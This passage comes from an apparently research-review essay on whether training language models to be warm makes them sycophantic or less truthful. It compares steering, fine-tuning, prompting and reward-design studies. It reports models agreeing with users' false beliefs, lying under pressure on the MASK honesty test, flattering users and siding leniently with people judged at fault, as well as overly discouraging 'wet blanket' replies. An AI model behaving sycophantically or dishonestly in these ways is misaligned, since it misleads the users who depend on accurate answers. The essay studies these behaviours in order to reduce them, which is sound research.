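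Intensity had a more consistent effect. On the political questions, calmer steering reduced agreement to 61% and more intense steering raised it to 84%. This is hard to reconcile with the link between calm and sycophancy in Claude. The models may differ, or a "calm" direction taken from stories may include contentment as well as low intensity.

### Warm wording with the content held fixed

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, used a purer measure of warmth. They had language models reply to 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, from very cold to very warm, keeping the facts, advice and degree of agreement the same. For 503 of the prompts, the right reply contradicted the user. An automated check found no replies to these prompts that endorsed the user's mistake, at any level of warmth.

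The warmth direction from these replies still overlapped with a sycophancy direction in Llama 2 7B Chat. The warm replies hadn't agreed with anyone's mistakes, so the overlap probably came from the model itself. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model favored the sycophantic option in one test and the warm option in another.

| Steering | Sycophantic option | Warm option |
|---|---|---|
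| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Toward warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Away from sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Toward warmth and away from sycophancy | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| The same, after separating the two directions | 51.5 | 42.0–43.0 |

Steering away from sycophancy more than halved the model's preference for warm replies. Separating the warmth and sycophancy directions recovered 12 or 13 points of warmth without increasing sycophancy, but the model was still less warm than it had been without steering. The overlap between the directions, which simple algebra could remove, therefore accounted for only part of the link.

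Steering the model toward warmth didn't make it more sycophantic. It already chose the sycophantic option 85% of the time, which left little room for an increase, but the result still doesn't fit well with the idea that any push toward warmth makes a model agree more. The very warm replies were also longer than the very cold ones for about 80% of the prompts, so the steering direction may partly reflect length.

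If warmth and agreement also overlap in other models, that could help explain the sycophancy in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Their rewritten replies were meant to keep the original content, but training on them could still have shifted the models along a direction that warmth and agreement already shared. But Llama 2 Chat had been through preference training, so its overlap could have come from raters' preferences as easily as from human text.

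### Praise without agreement

Models appear to represent compliments, one of the most obvious ways to be friendly, separately from agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used simple sums and facts that the models knew. The user's claim was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and some replies included praise such as "You are brilliant". These variations let the researchers find separate directions for praise, for agreeing with a true claim and for agreeing with a false one.

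In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, agreement with a user who was right and agreement with a user who was wrong had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, so the model was distinguishing the two cases even though its reply would repeat the user's answer in both. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement in every layer.

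Steering confirmed that the behaviors are separate. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3 30B, steering toward agreement with false claims changed the rate of such agreement by 16.6 percentage points, while the largest change in either of the other behaviors averaged 1.0 point. Steering toward praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the others by at most 0.4 on average. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where a 38.8-point change in praise came with a change of up to 7.9 points in the other behaviors.

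On a harder set of questions based on common misconceptions, the model agreed with misinformation about half the time before any steering. Adding the praise direction had no measurable effect on that rate.

These experiments show that a model can flatter someone without accepting their mistakes. They don't show how often it does so unprompted, because the researchers deliberately paired praise with agreement and disagreement equally often. Flattery is also a narrow and somewhat superficial form of warmth. Together with the emotion experiments, the result suggests that if something in these models makes them more likely to agree, it is more likely a general emotional tone than the habit of paying compliments.

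### What overlapping directions can and can't establish

An overlap between two directions describes one model after one course of training. If warmth and agreement had to go together, every model would show the link and no adjustment would weaken it. But Gemma lost its positive emotion without becoming harsh, and Llama 2 recovered some warmth when researchers separated the two directions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that even two forms of sycophancy, agreement with mistaken facts and agreement with opinions, are closely aligned in some models and more distinct in others. This is also a reason for caution about the many tests here that use only opinions.

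Two behaviors can also be linked when their directions barely overlap. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models toward roles such as a skeptic or a judge. This reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy direction did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen, even though the role directions had little overlap with the purpose-built one. Two directions at right angles can still affect the same behavior through later layers.

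Some behaviors may not have a usable direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a failed search for a direction that controls whether a model gives in when a user pushes back. Even successful steering shows only the effect of adding a direction from outside, and a model might produce its everyday sycophantic replies in some other way.

The experiments that measured warmth and sycophancy together all used finished chatbots, so their results can't show whether the link came from human writing, chatbot writing or raters. OLMo 3's developers have published many checkpoints from its pretraining, which makes a better test possible. Researchers could extract a warmth direction before any fine-tuning, steer the base model along it and measure how often the model agrees with false claims. If steering made it agree more often, raters and fine-tuning examples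 could not be the cause.

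## Is warmth to blame, or the fine-tuning?

The errors of warm models may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from human text or raters' preferences. Fine-tuning on almost any new data can make a model worse at things it used to do well. Shi and colleagues argue that this explains much of the damage Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth.

### Forgetting and distribution shift

A model's abilities all depend on the same set of numbers, called weights. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the example replies more likely, but doesn't protect abilities the examples don't use. A model can therefore get worse at algebra while it learns to write cover letters. Researchers call this forgetting, although the model may still have the knowledge and just use it less reliably.

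Forgetting is more likely when the training data differs from the tasks the model faces afterwards, a mismatch called distribution shift. ShareGPT consists of conversations about code, stories, advice and much else, often with many turns. Most accuracy tests consist of single questions with one right answer, so training on ShareGPT gives a model little practice at such questions.

If forgetting is the cause, the tone of the training replies hardly matters, so a model trained on the same conversations in their original wording should get worse too.

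### Training on the original replies

To test this, Shi and colleagues built a larger version of the ShareGPT training set. They sorted the conversations into the same six types and took 2,667 of each, because the rarest type, advice, had only that many. After removing 132 conversations in which only one side spoke, they had 15,870, almost ten times as many as in the original experiment.

They made three versions of this set:

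- no-tone, which kept ChatGPT's original replies
- warm, which rewrote every reply with the instructions from the original experiment
- adaptive, which rewrote each reply in a tone that suited the topic

The adaptive replies were direct on factual and technical questions, firm when the user had made a mistake, professional on medical, legal and other risky topics, and warm only when the user needed support.

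The researchers trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version, using the same settings. The models were Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering. They then tested the models on 11 benchmarks with 6,716 questions in total, covering mathematics, logic, code, general and medical knowledge, safety, sycophancy, honesty and empathy. The table shows how much scores on five of them changed after this training, in percentage points.

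| Test | Llama, no-tone | Llama, warm | Qwen, no-tone | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, no-tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| Medical-o1 (medical reasoning) | −1 | −2 | −12 | −14 | −10 | −10 |

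No-tone training lowered scores by an average of 6.7 points across the three models and the four tests of general and medical knowledge, and warm training lowered them by 6.6. Both losses are close to the 7.43 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found on plain questions. Someone who compared the warm models only with their originals would have attributed to warmth a loss that also happened without it.

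This is good evidence that training on ShareGPT can damage small models whatever the tone, but weaker evidence that warmth does no further damage. The warm versions of Llama and Qwen did about a point worse than the no-tone versions on average, and DeepSeek's much better result cancels this out. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and on a test with 500 questions, two models can easily differ by 5 points by chance.

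The mathematics scores are especially hard to interpret. Llama originally solved 39% of the GSM8K problems, but 65% with a warm system prompt and no further training. The researchers think the long prompt helped it organize its reasoning. If so, a drop of 14 points may reflect a change in how Llama sets out its answers rather than a loss of mathematical ability.

### Training on material closer to the tests

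If the mismatch causes the damage, better-matched training data should prevent it. Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 examples from ten datasets on mathematics, logic, law, medicine, safety, sycophancy and emotional support. GPT-4o wrote a warm reply and an adaptive reply to each prompt.

After warm training on this "task-aligned" set, scores on the same four knowledge tests fell by only 0.7 points on average. The small drop is partly unsurprising, because the set included practice questions from MedQA and Medical-o1. But it included none from TruthfulQA or TriviaQA, and Llama's and DeepSeek's scores on those two tests didn't change, while Qwen's fell by 2 points on one and 3 on the other. Training a model on uniformly warm replies therefore doesn't always make it worse at recalling facts.

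The comparison with ShareGPT is less clear because the task-aligned training was also much shorter. At 32 examples per update, it took about 150 weight updates instead of about 500.

Warm training on the task-aligned set may also have made the models less warm than warm training on ShareGPT did. On CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions on which GPT-4o rates replies for empathy from 1 to 5, warm training on ShareGPT raised Llama's score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. Warm training on the task-aligned set raised them by only 0.14 and 0.09, and it lowered Qwen's by 0.39. The researchers regard CounselBench as a narrow measure, and warm-trained models usually scored highest on six other measures of empathy. Still, if the models became only slightly warmer, we would expect their truthfulness to fall only slightly.

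The researchers didn't train a no-tone version on the task-aligned set, so it is hard to tell how much that data helped and whether warmth itself still made the model slightly less truthful.

### Honesty fell where knowledge held up

The task-aligned results look worse for warmth on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict what it believes when pressured by a prompt. For example, the model is told to write a persuasive article proving that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. The researchers separately establish what the model believes, and GPT-4o judges which belief the article expresses. The table shows the percentage of honest results.

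| Model | Original | ShareGPT, no-tone | ShareGPT, warm | ShareGPT, adaptive | Task-aligned, warm | Task-aligned, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50 | 34 | 42 | 70 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen | 31 | 63 | 65 | 68 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 42 | 57 | 72 | 55 | 62 |

Warm training on the task-aligned set made all three models less honest, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Adaptive training on the same prompts left every model more honest than warm training did. Only the replies differed, so distribution shift is a poor explanation for the gap. The paper's title begins *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat*, but these results make that conclusion too strong, at least for uniform warmth and this kind of honesty.

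MASK has only 125 prompts here, so two models' scores must differ by about 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Llama's drop in honesty is clearly larger than that, DeepSeek's is barely larger, and Qwen's is smaller. The scores also change for reasons unrelated to warmth. No-tone training on ShareGPT doubled Qwen's honesty score and cut DeepSeek's by more than a third, and the warm versions were more honest than the no-tone ones in all three models.

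The adaptive replies may also have differed in content. GPT-4o wrote the task-aligned replies from scratch, and the instructions for the firm replies called for a different response to a mistaken user as well as a cooler tone. Models trained on the adaptive set may have learned to resist pressure because that set contained more examples of resistance.

### Agreement with false beliefs

Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test provides little evidence about whether warmth makes models agree with mistaken users. Its 900 questions cover philosophy, politics and language research. Each question describes a user with a certain opinion and asks the model to choose an answer. A model counts as sycophantic if it picks the answer the user would pick, whether or not the user is mistaken.

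Before any training, Llama chose the user's answer 96.3% of the time, Qwen 93.6% and DeepSeek 95.7%, which left almost no room for training to raise these rates. Adaptive training on the task-aligned set produced the largest improvement, but Llama still agreed with the user 90.4% of the time afterward.

The questions are also about matters of opinion, where the user may be right. Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophancy test, none of the 11 benchmarks adds a user's false belief to a factual question.

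### Warmth without fine-tuning

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't cause forgetting. Shi and colleagues tested Llama and GPT-4o-mini with increasingly warm system prompts. The table shows Llama's scores, in percent.

| Prompt | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Medical-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, with no emotional language | 74 | 55 | 43 |
| Light warmth | 74 | 56 | 44 |
| Moderate warmth | 74 | 53 | 40 |
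| Extreme warmth | 68 | 52 | 34 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues' "closest friend" prompt | 58 | 43 | 22 |

Llama lost no accuracy with a friendly tone, but it became much less accurate with an intensely warm one. GPT-4o-mini was more robust. With the "closest friend" prompt, it lost about 1 point on TruthfulQA and 2 on MedQA, and gained 2 on Medical-o1. It also lost 11 points on TriviaQA, perhaps partly because that test accepts only an exact match, so a chattier answer can fail.

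These losses can't come from training on ShareGPT, but they may not come from warmth alone. The milder prompts include a request for accurate answers, while the two warmest don't mention accuracy, and the "extreme" prompt makes emotional connection the highest priority. Llama may have become less accurate because it followed these instructions.

Prompting for accuracy can reduce warmth. *FIGS* (2026), a test of eight recent models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, found that a system prompt putting accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model. In seven of the eight, the same prompt made the model more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved. With a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth, this still happened in two of the four models tested, but not in the other two. Forgetting can't explain this link either, since nobody retrained the models.

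Shi and colleagues also ran one experiment with reinforcement learning. They rewarded Qwen2.5 7B for empathy, as scored by another model, with smaller rewards for general quality and short replies. Its CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its scores fell from 35% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 26% to 20% on MASK honesty, while TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores didn't change and its MedQA score rose by 2 points.

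This run used no ShareGPT data, so the mismatch with old ChatGPT conversations can't explain the losses. But it had no comparison model trained on the same prompts with a reward for something other than empathy, so the researchers' own objection to the original warmth experiment applies here too. It is also a single run, and the drop on MASK amounts to only seven or eight prompts.

### Two controls that disagree

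Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out damage from fine-tuning by training cold models on the same conversations with the warmth removed. Those models mostly kept their accuracy, but Shi and colleagues' no-tone models, which were also trained on ShareGPT conversations, became less accurate.

Both results could be right. Suppose a change in accuracy is the sum of separate effects: *d* for training on these conversations at all, *r* for having another model rewrite the replies, *w* for a warm tone, and *c* for a cold one.

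| Training replies | Who trained on them | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Shi and colleagues | *d* |
| Warm | Both groups | *d* + *r* + *w* |
| Cold | Ibrahim and colleagues | *d* + *r* + *c* |

In Shi and colleagues' results, the first two changes were both about −7 points, so *r* + *w* was about zero. Perhaps neither rewriting nor warmth has an effect, but the result would be the same if rewriting added 4 points and warmth subtracted 4.

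Rewriting could well have helped. The original replies came from early versions of ChatGPT, so training on the no-tone set taught newer models to imitate an older and often weaker one. A rewrite may have tidied those replies as well as warming them. This would fit DeepSeek's results, which were at least as good after warm training as after no-tone training on all five tests in the first table.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm training lowered accuracy on plain questions by about 7 points, while cold training lowered it little or not at all, so *w* was well below *c*. The simplest explanation is that warmth reduces accuracy and coldness has no effect. Another is that the training itself reduced accuracy in every model, but the direct, efficient style of the cold replies made up for the loss. The researchers concede that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

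The damage from training, *d*, was probably also smaller in their experiment. The cold control covered only Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, all much larger than 8 billion parameters, and large models tend to be harder to damage. The training was lighter too. If each conversation counts as one example, their open models went through about 200 updates, each at half the learning rate that Shi and colleagues used.

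Llama 3.1 8B is the only model both groups trained. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 8.6 points, which looks like forgetting. They didn't train a cold version of it, so Shi and colleagues' objection is strong for this model.

Yet forgetting doesn't easily explain why, on average across the five models, warm training reduced accuracy more when the user was sad or stated a false belief. If a model had merely forgotten facts, its accuracy should fall by about the same amount whatever the user says.

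The two groups also measured accuracy differently. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o mark free-text answers. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA and exact matching for TriviaQA. A model can fail either kind of test by answering in the wrong format. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoided multiple choice for their main tests because warmth training disrupts the format of a model's answers. They repeated the warm rewriting on four small models, but studied harmful requests rather than factual errors. They too blame the training examples rather than empathy itself.

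Multiple-choice tests can also miss errors, as MMLU did for most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models, so some of Shi and colleagues' tests might not detect such errors.

Shi and colleagues have shown that small models can lose as much accuracy from ordinary fine-tuning on ShareGPT as from warmth training on the same data. This weakens any estimate of warmth's effect that compares a warm model only with the model before fine-tuning. The finding does much less to explain errors that depend on what the user feels or believes.

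### Does an emotional user make it worse?

The two groups also disagree about emotional messages. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user was sad. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark, EmoFact, from 1,664 questions in ten of their tests. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each question, which gave 13,312 versions. They tested Llama and DeepSeek in their original, warm and adaptive forms, using the models trained on the task-aligned set.

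Emotional messages lowered scores on the four knowledge tests by about 3 points on average in the original models and by 2.5 points in the warm ones. Sad messages alone lowered DeepSeek's scores by about 3 points in both versions. Emotion therefore didn't widen the accuracy gap between the warm models and their originals.

However, the warm models tested on EmoFact aren't very similar to Ibrahim and colleagues' models. They came from the task-aligned training, which had barely raised their CounselBench scores. The researchers didn't run EmoFact on the models they had trained on warm ShareGPT replies, which would have been a closer match. The questions also kept their exam-style instructions, so a sad sentence may have had less influence than it would in an ordinary chat.

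EmoFact also found, surprisingly, that emotional messages made the models more honest on MASK in all six configurations, by 5 to 24 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion puts a model into a more careful mode that prioritizes honest help over agreement.

The original Llama may have become distracted rather than more honest when the prompt included an emotional sentence. When the sentence came after the question, Llama's honesty score rose by 24 points, but its score on Medical-o1 fell by 26. When the sentence came first, neither score moved by more than a point. The researchers noticed that Llama sometimes answered an emotional medical question by recommending crisis services. If it responded the same way to a distressed person who wanted an article about a faked moon landing, it wouldn't write the article, and there would be no lie for MASK to count.

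### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The missing control is a neutral rewrite. Researchers could have one model rewrite every reply in a set of conversations three times, starting from the original each time. One version would be warm, one cold, and one in plain language with no change of tone. The researchers would keep the original replies as a fourth set and check that all four sets were equally accurate and corrected the same mistakes.

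In the algebra above, the neutral rewrite gives *d* + *r*. Subtracting it from the warm result leaves *w*, the effect of warmth alone, and subtracting it from the cold result leaves *c*.

The researchers would train small and large models on each set for the same number of updates, repeating each run several times to measure chance variation. They would also have to confirm that the warm models were about as warm as those in the original experiment. The test questions should require free-text answers and come in four forms: plain, with a sad user, with a false belief, and with both.

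If forgetting is the cause, the neutral and warm models should lose about the same amount of accuracy, and the losses should grow with the amount of training and appear on plain questions. If warmth is the cause, the neutral models should stay about as accurate as their originals while the warm ones become less accurate. A gap that appeared only when the user was sad or mistaken would suggest that the warm models could still answer correctly but had become less likely to do so.

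## Can training keep the warmth and remove the errors?

The most direct way to test whether warmth must reduce truthfulness is to try to train a model that has both. If one model becomes warmer and stays just as truthful, the two don't have to conflict at that level of warmth. A failure would prove much less, because a better method might still succeed.

The best results so far show a modest gain in warmth along with better accuracy. Very warm models still tend to lose some accuracy, but nobody appears to have combined the most promising methods yet.

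### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to measure warmth and truthfulness in the same model, because a developer can reduce sycophancy by making a model colder. It should include users who are upset, mistaken or both, since a warm speaker is most tempted to bend the truth with them.

People should also judge the warmth, because automatic scores can be poor substitutes. Shi and colleagues checked how often several such scores agreed with people about which of two replies was more empathetic. GPT-4o agreed with them 78% of the time. SocioT Warmth, the friend-versus-stranger score that Ibrahim and colleagues used, agreed only 31% of the time. (Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate their models, so their finding that the models became warmer doesn't depend on that score alone.)

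Some tests also count a kind tone as an endorsement. *FIGS* tested this with 50 pairs of replies to people seeking advice. Both replies in a pair had the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but only one reached a flattering conclusion. The validation score from ELEPHANT, a sycophancy benchmark, flagged both replies in 48 of the pairs, so a developer who trained against it would remove kindness along with flattery. The judge built for *FIGS* told the two replies apart in 48 pairs.

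Human ratings have a similar problem. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathic (a correlation of 0.32) and more agreeable (0.47). Two of the scale's components, uncritical agreement and excitement, correlated with higher empathy ratings, while fawning had no reliable link with them. A good test would therefore ask people to compare the warmth of replies that reach the same conclusion.

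### Examples of kind disagreement

The simplest remedy is to show a model how to correct people warmly. The instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues gave GPT-4o asked for "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and for replies that validate the user's feelings, but included no guidance on how to tell someone they are wrong. A better training set would contain many messages from mistaken users, each paired with a reply that comforts the user and corrects the mistake.

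The adaptive training that Shi and colleagues tested comes fairly close to keeping the warmth while removing the errors, though the replies to mistaken users were firm rather than warm. This shows that a model can learn to change its tone, but not that it can learn to be warm and candid in the same reply.

Suitable examples are not hard to produce. Hundreds of the very warm replies that Ogasawara and colleagues generated for their steering experiment contradict a mistaken user. Training one model on replies like these, and another on equally warm replies to users who are right, would show whether the missing corrections caused the original problem.

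### Making the user's opinion irrelevant

Another approach is to train a model not to let the user's opinion change its answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) starts with an ordinary multiple-choice question and records the model's answer. It then adds a remark favoring a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trains the model to give its original answer anyway. It tests the model on different questions, measuring sycophancy when the user's suggestion is included and accuracy when it is left out.

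The same paper warns that training on an older model's answers can pass on that model's weaknesses. The method avoids this problem because the model learns from its own recent answers. Shi and colleagues may have passed on such weaknesses when they trained new models on early ChatGPT replies.

Consistency training could reduce warmth if developers applied it carelessly. For example, a user might ask a question and add that they feel down and think the Earth is flat. If the training target is the model's reply to the question alone, the model learns to ignore the sadness as well as the mistake. A better target would be its reply to an equally sad user who states no belief. The model could then learn to ignore the opinion and still respond to the feeling.

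### Scoring warmth and correctness separately

Reinforcement learning allows developers to reward several qualities at once. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used five separate scores to reduce sycophancy. They gave a model a question with some evidence, recorded its answer, and then asked again with a user asserting an opinion on their own authority. In some versions the evidence contradicted that opinion. For mathematics and physics, the reward was

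*R* = *w*₁ · correctness + *w*₂ · use of evidence + *w*₃ · resistance to pressure + *w*₄ · right position − *w*₅ · empty agreement

Resistance to pressure means staying close to the answer the model gave before the user applied pressure. The "right position" term applies only when the evidence contradicts the user, and rewards the model for saying what the evidence supports. The last term penalizes hedging and repeating the user's opinion.

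The study scored how strongly a model's answers under high pressure contradicted its answers under low pressure, from 0 to 1. On matters of opinion, training reduced this score from 0.081 to 0.049 in Mistral 7B and from 0.063 to 0.039 in Gemma 2. On a separate test with different kinds of pressure, training reduced how often a model adopted a user's wrong answer by up to 17 percentage points.

None of the five scores measures warmth, so the trained models may have become colder without the scores showing it. The penalty for hedging could discourage gentle phrasing. In an early version, replies shrank to fewer than 60 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room for sympathy.

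The empathy training run by Shi and colleagues rewarded warmth directly. A smaller part of the reward depended on a judge model's ratings of accuracy and other qualities, but the judge had no answer key. Factual recall and honesty still fell, so a judge's general impression of accuracy may not be enough to protect them.

A developer could combine the two approaches by rewarding both warmth and correctness, with answers checked against a key. The result would depend on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and warmth earns up to 2. If the reward adds them, a wrong answer with 1.8 points of warmth beats a correct one with 0.6, by 1.8 to 1.6. If warmth counts only when the answer is correct, the wrong answer scores zero, so warmth can't make up for a mistake.

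### Correcting a biased reward

Developers who already have a reward model can subtract the part that favors agreement. Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward

*r*corrected(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *λ* · *A*(*x*, *y*)

where *A* is 1 if the reply endorses a user's false belief and 0 otherwise. They worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing this kind of agreement. With *β* as the penalty for moving away from the reference model, as before, it is

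*λ* = *β* · ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/*β*) over the reference model's agreeing replies and *m*₀ is the same average over its corrections. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed.

Suppose, for example, that a model replies warmly to half of all mistaken users. It agrees with the user in 35% of its warm replies and 5% of its cool ones, or 20% overall. The reward model adds 0.1 for warmth and nothing for agreement, and *β* is 0.1.

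| Stage | Warm replies | Replies that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% |
| After training for warmth | 73% | 27% |
| After the same training with the penalty | 71% | 20% |

Training for warmth alone makes the model agree more often, even though nothing rewards agreement, because it already tended to agree when it replied warmly. A penalty of about 0.04 removes the increase and lowers warmth by only 2 points.

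The penalty reduces warmth little here because the model already writes many warm corrections. If its replies were warm if and only if they agreed with the user, holding agreement at its starting level would hold warmth there too. Developers may need to train such a model on examples of kind disagreement before a better reward can make those replies common.

Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their minimal penalty in a full training run. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a program picked the best of several replies, and subtracting a measure of agreement from each reply's score reduced sycophancy. The hard part is detecting agreement reliably. A reply can support a false belief by emphasizing the facts that favor it, and a model may learn in training to write such replies if they escape the penalty.

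### Whose approval the model learns from

Developers can also change who supplies the reward. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to be empathetic by having it talk to users played by another model. The reward was how those users reported feeling at the end. In the standard version, about a quarter of the users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from zero to a half.

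They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed half of the posters. The original model sided with 34% of the posters the forum had blamed, and models trained without validation-seeking users sided with 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised the rate by 3 to 4 points. At 3 points per increase, a model trained with half validation-seeking users would side with about half of the posters the forum had blamed.

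After training, the models sided more often with everyone, including posters the forum had cleared, but they were no worse at telling who was at fault. The models had no information about what each user wanted, so they apparently learned a single, more lenient standard that pleased users who wanted validation without losing much reward from the others.

The lenient standard also affected people who had asked for the truth, so users can't rely on asking for honesty to undo this kind of training. When blamed posters asked to be told if they were wrong, the models' rate of siding with them still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points without the request.

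The result is good evidence that sycophancy depends on training, since the researchers changed only the mix of users and sycophancy changed with it. It is weaker evidence that a model can become warmer without becoming less truthful. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the original model scored 50.3, and the trained ones scored between 48 and 58 with no clear pattern. The models trained without validation-seekers may have avoided sycophancy without becoming noticeably warmer.

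Zhang and colleagues also tried penalizing endorsement directly, with inconsistent results. One version of the penalty lowered endorsement in one training run and raised it in another. They didn't test the exact penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, but their results suggest that a correction that works in theory may not work reliably in training.

### Written principles

Some developers describe the character they want and train the model to match it. *Open Character Training* (2025) did this with three openly available models and 11 characters, including a humorous one and a loving one. Each character had a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to use playful banter while remaining respectful. A researcher could train one model on the loving constitution and another on the same constitution with an added commitment to correct mistakes. Comparing the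 two would show how much the added commitment changes the model's behavior.

Large developers publish longer documents of this kind, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version that made "warm, empathetic, and helpful" the default style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the document in October 2026 around five values, including care as well as honesty and transparency.

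*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped much of the spec's detailed advice on style. The spec now defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. It defines care as attending to people's circumstances, following social norms and doing work people can rely on. By this definition, a model that comforts someone with a falsehood isn't caring, because the person can't rely on what it told them.

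Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people set for themselves. Claude should be tactful but must not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift. It may still choose what to emphasize, as Ann does when she praises one good metaphor in Bob's poem.

These documents set out what the companies want, but training may not achieve it. They may also give little help where kindness and truth conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A model needs more guidance to answer a grieving user who asks whether they could have prevented a death, when the honest answer is "possibly", than to tell a cheerful user that the Earth is round.

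### GPT-5 and Claude

OpenAI tried to combine warmth and truthfulness in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. After problems with GPT-4o's flattery, it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and users complained that the new model felt cold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. Within days, the company made the model friendlier by adding small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes OpenAI's statement that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality".

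If those tests were sound, OpenAI made the model warmer without making it more sycophantic. That fits the finding by Vennemeyer and colleagues that models represent praise separately from agreement. But OpenAI called the changes subtle, so they are weak evidence about a model that talks like a close friend. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objects that OpenAI didn't explain how praising what users type differs from sycophancy. "Good question" is harmless after a good question, but a model that says it to everyone is telling some of them a small white lie.

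Anthropic reported a change in the other direction between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. According to the Sonnet 5 system card, which describes the model's test results, sycophancy had "markedly improved", but there were slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning ones that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. This looks like a small version of the tradeoff, but two generations of a model differ in many ways, so the same training may not have caused both changes.

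Company tests can also miss subtle sycophancy. OpenAI's automated evaluations of behavior generally looked good before it released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. Zhang and colleagues found that a standard sycophancy test can miss it too. Their trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original on that test, although the same training had raised the rate of siding with blamed posters by 6 to 25 points.

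The standard test asked mostly about facts, while the posts were about personal conflicts. A model can maintain that Paris is the capital of France when a user disagrees, and still tell a user who shouted at his sister that he did nothing wrong. A report of low sycophancy therefore means little unless it describes what the testers asked.

This problem seems common in models built for empathy. Zhang and colleagues tested six usable ones that other groups had trained and released. When blamed posters had asked for honesty, five of the six sided with them more often than the models they were built from did. The largest increase was in Kardia-R1, from 30% to 64%. These models differ from their originals in several ways, so the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

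### The remaining cost of being very warm

The clearest comparison of moderate and high warmth comes from system prompts rather than training. Shi and colleagues tested one prompt that put accuracy before warmth and another that asked for warmth but warned against sycophancy. The table compares these with a minimal prompt and an extremely warm one. Empathy is GPT-4o's rating from 1 to 5 on mental-health questions, and the other scores are percentages.

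| Model and prompt | Empathy | TruthfulQA | MedQA | MASK honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, minimal | 3.47 | 74 | 55 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy first | 3.78 | 80 | 59 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, warmth with a warning | 3.77 | 80 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, extreme warmth | 4.69 | 68 | 52 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, minimal | 3.67 | 82 | 76 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first | 3.79 | 85 | 77 | 66 |
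| GPT-4o-mini, warmth with a warning | 3.79 | 85 | 77 | 58 |
| GPT-4o-mini, extreme warmth | 4.73 | 81 | 74 | 51 |

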